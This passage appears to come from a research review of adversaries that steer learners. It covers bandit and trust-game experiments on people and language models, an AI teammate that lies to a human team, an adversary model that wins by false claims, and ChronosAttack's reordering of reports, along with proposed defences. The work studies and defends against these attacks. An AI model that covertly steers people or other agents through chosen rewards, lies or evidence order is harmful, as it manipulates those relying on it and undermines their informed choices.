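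The adversary has to know the right answer and what each player thinks before it speaks, and its model relies on everyone finding out quickly who was right. A medical team may not find out for months, if ever. The researchers say these requirements make the attack largely ineffective in the real world, and they give this as a reason why publishing it is safe. They also suggest that slow feedback could increase the harm, because people would take longer to notice that the AI was unreliable. Both statements can be true only if slow feedback hinders the adversary more than it hinders the team, which the experiment didn't test.

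### Language models in the players' place

The researchers also had four language models divide the points: GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model was shown who had been right in earlier rounds and the team's answers and chat, but not the question, since it might have known the answer. The adversary bases its decisions on who was right, not on how the points were divided, so the researchers could replay the human games without changing its lies.

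Over all 25 rounds, DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than the human teams, and the other three models scored slightly lower. Every model scored significantly less during the attack, even though the models had been told in the instructions that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose.

The two models that reason step by step before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, lost the most. The researchers suggest that an early error grows as the reasoning proceeds, but also note that these models did best before the attack, so they had more to lose. An experiment that planted the same false answer at different points in the reasoning could separate the two explanations.

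The test has other limits. The chat logs improved GPT-4o-mini's scores, so the models were partly reading the reactions of people whom the AI had already misled. The instructions also contained an example that counts a player with the wrong answer in place of one with the right answer, and so awards 55 points when the rules give 45. This error may not have mattered, but it concerns the rule the models were meant to apply. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their results are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

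### Outside the laboratory

All of these results come from experiments, and none of the studies documents a trained adversary steering the users of a real service. A recommender system that learns to increase clicks is similar in that it chooses what people see and its reward depends on what they do next. But it could get more clicks just by better predicting what people already like. To document steering, researchers would have to show that the system changed people's later choices, for instance by comparing its users with others the service had randomly assigned to a version that doesn't learn. They would also need the service's records of what it showed and why, which outsiders rarely have. George and colleagues write that billions of people use systems that control rewards, and that no practical method for detecting covert steering by these systems existed before their own proposal. If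 they are right, the lack of a documented case in these studies is weak evidence that such steering doesn't happen.

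## Tests on language models

A language model is easier to study than a person because it can play the bandit task hundreds of times and start afresh each time. Zhang and colleagues applied Dezfouli and colleagues' whole method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the scores come from an earlier generation.

The prompt told the model it was a space explorer looking for gold coins on Planet X or Planet Y, with an unknown chance of finding gold on each. Before every choice, the model received a list of its earlier visits and whether each had yielded 100 coins or nothing. It then had to answer with a single letter.

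Zhang and colleagues first recorded ordinary play, in which both planets gave a reward 25% of the time. They ran 100 games of 100 trials with GPT-4 and 200 such games with each of the other models. They then trained an adversary for each model, always with Planet X as the target. The last column of the table shows the rise in target choices as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

| Model | Target choices in ordinary play | Target choices under the adversary | Share of the possible rise |
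|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% | 84% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% | 87% |

GPT-3.5 chose the target close to 70% of the time, the rate Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary achieved with people, while the other three models chose it almost every time. Part of this difference may come from how easy each learner is to predict. Two hundred games by one language model probably resemble each other more than single games by hundreds of people, so a network fitted to the model's choices has less variety to capture.

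### Why an early preference lasts

GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 rarely switched planets, whatever the outcome. They switched about 40 percentage points less often than people after an unrewarded choice and about 30 points less often after a rewarded one. GPT-3.5 switched about as often as people after a rewarded choice and about 13 points less often after an unrewarded one.

The averages for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 in ordinary play therefore combine games spent mostly on X with games spent mostly on Y. Zhang and colleagues report an average consistency of 0.94 for both models. If this means that the favored planet received 94% of the visits in a typical game, GPT-4 must have settled on X in about 58% of its games and DeepSeek-V3 in about 64%. Under the adversary, the models visited X on 93% and 95% of trials, about what they would do if they settled on X in every game. The adversary probably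 changed which planet they settled on but not their tendency to settle on one.

The sample games that Zhang and colleagues plot fit this account. The adversaries gave X a large share of its rewards at the start, then only enough to keep the model choosing X. They could safely use up Y's rewards because the models rarely switched from X. GPT-3.5 began to try Y again once the rewards for X ran out, which helps explain its lower score.

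Gemini-1.5's starting average of 38% X visits is puzzling. The reported test statistic implies a standard deviation of only about 12 points between games, but a model that settles early and rarely switches should produce games near 0% or 100%. The size of its rise under the adversary is therefore uncertain, though this doesn't affect the 94% it reached.

### Would a fixed schedule have worked?

Zhang and colleagues did not try a fixed schedule, which might work almost as well on learners this rigid. Suppose a model alternates between the planets until one gives a reward, then visits that planet for the rest of the game. A fixed schedule could reward X on the first two trials and leave all of Y's rewards until the last 25 trials. If the model started with X, it would choose X 100 times. If it started with Y, it would get no reward, switch to X on trial 2 and choose X 99 times. This schedule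 would beat all four adversaries in the table without any information about the model's choices.

Real models are less rigid than this, and a closed-loop adversary can respond when one leaves the target. But if models seldom leave it, responding adds little. So, as with people, the result doesn't show that steering requires a trained adversary.

The choice of target also matters. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-1.5 leaned toward Y in ordinary play, so a prior preference for X, the target, can't explain their results. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 already leaned slightly toward X, and nobody tested whether an adversary could move them to Y as easily. Making Y the target in half of the games and adding games with a simple static schedule would answer both questions.

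### Rigidity in later models

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), who had also worked on the adversarial test, ran a similar test without an adversary in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*. They gave GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and a DeepSeek model almost the same prompt. Each model played 200 games of 100 trials in each condition. The conditions varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and a related setting that excludes unlikely answers.

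When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time and the output was least random, the models made at least 80% of their visits to one planet in 90 to 97% of games. After an unrewarded visit, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched 3% of the time and GPT-4.1 switched 9% of the time. On the first trial, the models almost always chose X, the planet listed first in the prompt. An adversary with X as its target would therefore start with an advantage, and rewarding the first trial might be enough to keep the models on X in many games.

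Rigidity did the models little harm when one planet was clearly better. When X rewarded them 75% of the time and Y 25%, they chose X on 95 to 98% of trials at the least random setting. But X was also their opening choice. A version in which Y rewarded them more often would show whether they could find the better planet after starting on the worse one.

Adding randomness is a poor remedy. At the highest temperature, Gemini-2.5 switched far more often in this second task, but its rewards fell from about 74 per game to 50. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to invalid answers, but these made up around 2% of the total and could account for only about two of the lost rewards, so most of the loss must have another cause.

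Wang and colleagues also fitted a Q-learning model to the choices. In the games with equal planets, the fit gave learning rates of 0.09 to 0.22 and an inverse temperature β of almost exactly 5, the highest value they allowed. They conclude that the language models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically. But β = 5 is too low to explain the behavior. A planet that pays a quarter of the time has a value of about 0.25. If the other planet's value is 0, the softmax rule with β = 5 gives a 78% chance of staying. DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 stayed 97% of the time even after a miss.

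To reach 97%, the model would need a β of about 14 or an added tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of reward. The adversary would need different tactics in each case. With a very high β, a small difference in value decides the choice, so a few rewards found on Y could quickly undo a preference for X. A learner that mostly repeats itself would be hard to move from whichever option it started on, whether X or Y. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a repetition term in later work.

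Other experiments found similar behavior in GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4, GPT-5 and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, delegate arithmetic questions to one of two assistants. One assistant answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, all three models tended to commit to one assistant within the first few rounds, often the worse one.

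Committing early is risky because the first results are weak evidence of which assistant is better. A learner that tried each assistant once, kept the more successful one and broke ties at random would end up with the worse assistant 45% of the time. Over 50 rounds, a learner that made this mistake would get about five fewer correct answers on average. The UCB algorithm, which gives a bonus to options it has tried less often, chose the better assistant more reliably.

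*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes a related habit in a game about filling nets. It notes that people keep pursuing a goal long after a better one has appeared, and finds that GPT-5 persists even longer. When GPT-5 did switch, it picked the best alternative as efficiently as people did.

Not all language models explore poorly. In *TextBandit*, Damerla, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave four open-source models bandit tasks with feedback only in words. Most did worse than standard algorithms, but Qwen3-4B chose the best option 89.2% of the time and beat both the algorithms and larger models. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that language models improved at bandit tasks after training on examples of expert play or by reinforcement learning. Neither result shows how such models would respond to an adversary, since a model can find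 the best option quickly and still be slow to leave it after its rewards stop.

The results also call for caution because the models could give only one-letter answers. Wang and colleagues cut off each reply after a single token, the unit of text that a model produces at each step, so the models had no room to reason. A model that could work through its list of visits might take into account that it had tried Y only five times. That is little evidence against Y, since five misses in a row happen 24% of the time even if Y pays on a quarter of visits. It is unclear whether this kind of reasoning protects a model from steering, and in *Learning to Lie* the two models that reasoned step by step lost the most.

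### The trust game

Zhang and colleagues also had the four models play the investor in the trust game. Each model first played 200 games against a trustee that repaid at random. The researchers then trained a MAX and a FAIR adversary for each model and ran 50 games against each adversary.

MAX earned 377 units from GPT-3.5, compared with 273 from people. GPT-3.5 probably lost money, because it would have had to send more than 18.8 of its 20 units per round on average to finish with more than the 200 units it could have kept. It kept investing heavily even when it got little back.

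Gemini-1.5 did better, earning 224 units while MAX earned 205. These totals imply that Gemini-1.5 sent about 11.5 units per round and got back about 40% of the tripled money. Of the four models, it had responded most strongly to high repayments from the random trustee. This made its investments easy to influence, but MAX had to return money to do so.

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 rarely sent more than 10 units in a round, even after very generous repayments, and DeepSeek-V3's investments hardly changed with the repayment. MAX had to make occasional high repayments to keep them investing at all, and it earned less than they did. They also reduced their investments against FAIR, which left both sides with low earnings.

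A model can be easy to steer in one task and hard to exploit in another. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 followed the bandit adversary almost completely but gave MAX little in the trust game, while GPT-3.5 was the hardest of the four to steer in the bandit task but lost the most in the trust game. An investor in the trust game can resist by withholding money, but a bandit player has to pick one of two planets on every trial, and a habit of repeating the same choice helps the adversary.

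Zhang and colleagues link GPT-3.5's losses in the trust game to the same exploratory tendency that made it more flexible in the bandit task. The evidence fits at least as well with the explanation that GPT-3.5 gave too little weight to repayments, since it also invested heavily with FAIR after early rounds that repaid little or nothing.

A model's caution may also depend on a few words in its instructions. Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, gave several models $10 to invest in each of ten rounds with a program that always returned the same share of the tripled money. The researchers told the models to be helpful, to maximize profit or to seek risk. The table gives each model's final earnings as a share of the most it could have made.

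| Model and instruction | Receiver returns 0% | Receiver returns 50% | Receiver returns 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, maximize profit | 100% | 67% | 40% |
| o3-mini, seek risk | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1, maximize profit | 93% | 90% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1, seek risk | 57% | 99% | 98% |

When told to maximize profit, o3-mini sent almost nothing, even to a receiver that returned everything. When the receiver returned half, o3-mini earned 67% of the $150 available, exactly what an investor would earn by keeping all $100. When told to seek risk, it sent its whole $10 in every round to a receiver that never returned anything. A single measurement of how exploitable a model is may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model.

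DeepSeek-R1 adapted more. In its written reasoning, it planned to send small amounts at first and increase them if the receiver repaid. This plan works well when the receiver always returns the same share, but it might fail against MAX, which returns a lot early on and less later. Li and colleagues used no trained adversary, so their results don't show whether it would.

In *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), newer models also played a simpler trust game, choosing in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Only Qwen3-max and GPT-5-mini scored higher than both of two fixed rules, one that copies the opponent's last move and one that defects forever after a single defection. The other models' difficulty beating such simple rules suggests they adapt poorly to their opponents, but these opponents had not trained to exploit them.

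### Learning within a prompt

The models' weights never changed in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Everything a model learned during a game was in the list of past outcomes in its prompt, so removing that list would remove the effect of the steering. A service that saves a model's history and adds it to later prompts could carry the effect into new conversations.

Steering can last longer if the model trains on its own experience. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted opponent shaping, the method Lu and colleagues used on small networks, to Gemma-2-2b, a small Google language model. Two copies of the model played repeated games. One updated its weights after every 20-round episode, while the other updated only after five episodes and so learned to take the first one's training into account. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended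 up defecting against each other, but the slower-updating copy led its opponent into outcomes it could exploit. The paper also used the method to promote cooperation.

One possible defence is to train a model on attacked histories so that it learns how to learn from unreliable rewards. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) does this with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. The transformer learns bandit tasks from the history in its input, and the researchers train it and its attackers together over 20 rounds. But these attackers alter the rewards, so the training might not help against the bandit adversary, whose rewards are genuine.

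### Trained adversaries and newer models

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated Zhang and colleagues' full test on newer models. Each of the closest experiments leaves out part of the procedure.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained an adversary directly against GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights. They could run GPT-OSS-120B as often as they liked, so they didn't need a learner model, which removes the problem of covariate shift.

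The two models played a game about dividing coins. In each round, the players privately receive rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. The players exchange messages and then propose how many coins to take. Over many rounds, both do best by telling the truth and leaving the coins to whoever values them more.

After about 50 training steps, the adversary, a 7-billion-parameter model, began to take more than its share, and its lead grew as GPT-OSS-120B's reward fell. In some games the adversary claimed that it should get the coins because scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning, accepted this. A single training run against GPT-5 nano, also on low reasoning, gave a similar result. These exploits differ from steering with genuine rewards because they rely on false statements as well as incentives.

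Piche and colleagues also trained a model to cooperate with partners who cooperate and to punish those who don't. When they trained a new adversary against a frozen copy of this model, the adversary learned to cooperate, because no other strategy earned it more reward. Two of the eight training runs meant to produce this defence produced a greedy model instead.

*ChronosAttack* (Vashagh, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but used a fixed schedule instead of a trained adversary. Each model received three reports, for example on the reliability, risk and cost of cloud-backup providers, and then chose one of three companies. The attacker could only delay reports, by up to 136 milliseconds, which changed the order in which they arrived. The instructions were to use all the reports together and ignore their order. The table shows how often each model chose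 the target company in 30 runs per order.

| Model | Cloud backup, usual order | Cloud backup, changed order | Shipping, usual order | Shipping, changed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 83% | 10% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7% | 13% | 13% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 7% | 100% | 80% |

Vashagh found the orders by testing GPT-5.6 Sol and then used them unchanged on the other models. Gemini had chosen the target every time in the usual order, so it could not choose it more often, and with the new orders it chose it less often. As when Dezfouli and colleagues swapped their two bandit adversaries, a schedule designed for one learner did not reliably have the same effect on another. Orders chosen separately for each model might have had larger effects.

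The experiment shows sensitivity to the order of evidence, but each run ended in a single decision, whereas the bandit task involves repeated choices and rewards. The bandit adversary requires a learner that can reach very different decisions from the same true information, and the experiment shows that some newer models can.

Vashagh's simplest defence waits for all three reports, then presents them in a fixed order. With this defence, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude never chose the target. Another defence runs the model on all six possible orders and accepts an answer only if at least four agree. On the cloud-backup task, Claude's answers split three to three in all ten trials, so the second defence gave no answer, whereas the fixed order had hidden this disagreement from the user.

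Neither defence would help much against the bandit adversary. Shuffling the list of past visits would remove the influence of their order, but the list would still lack the rewards that Planet Y offered while the model was visiting Planet X.
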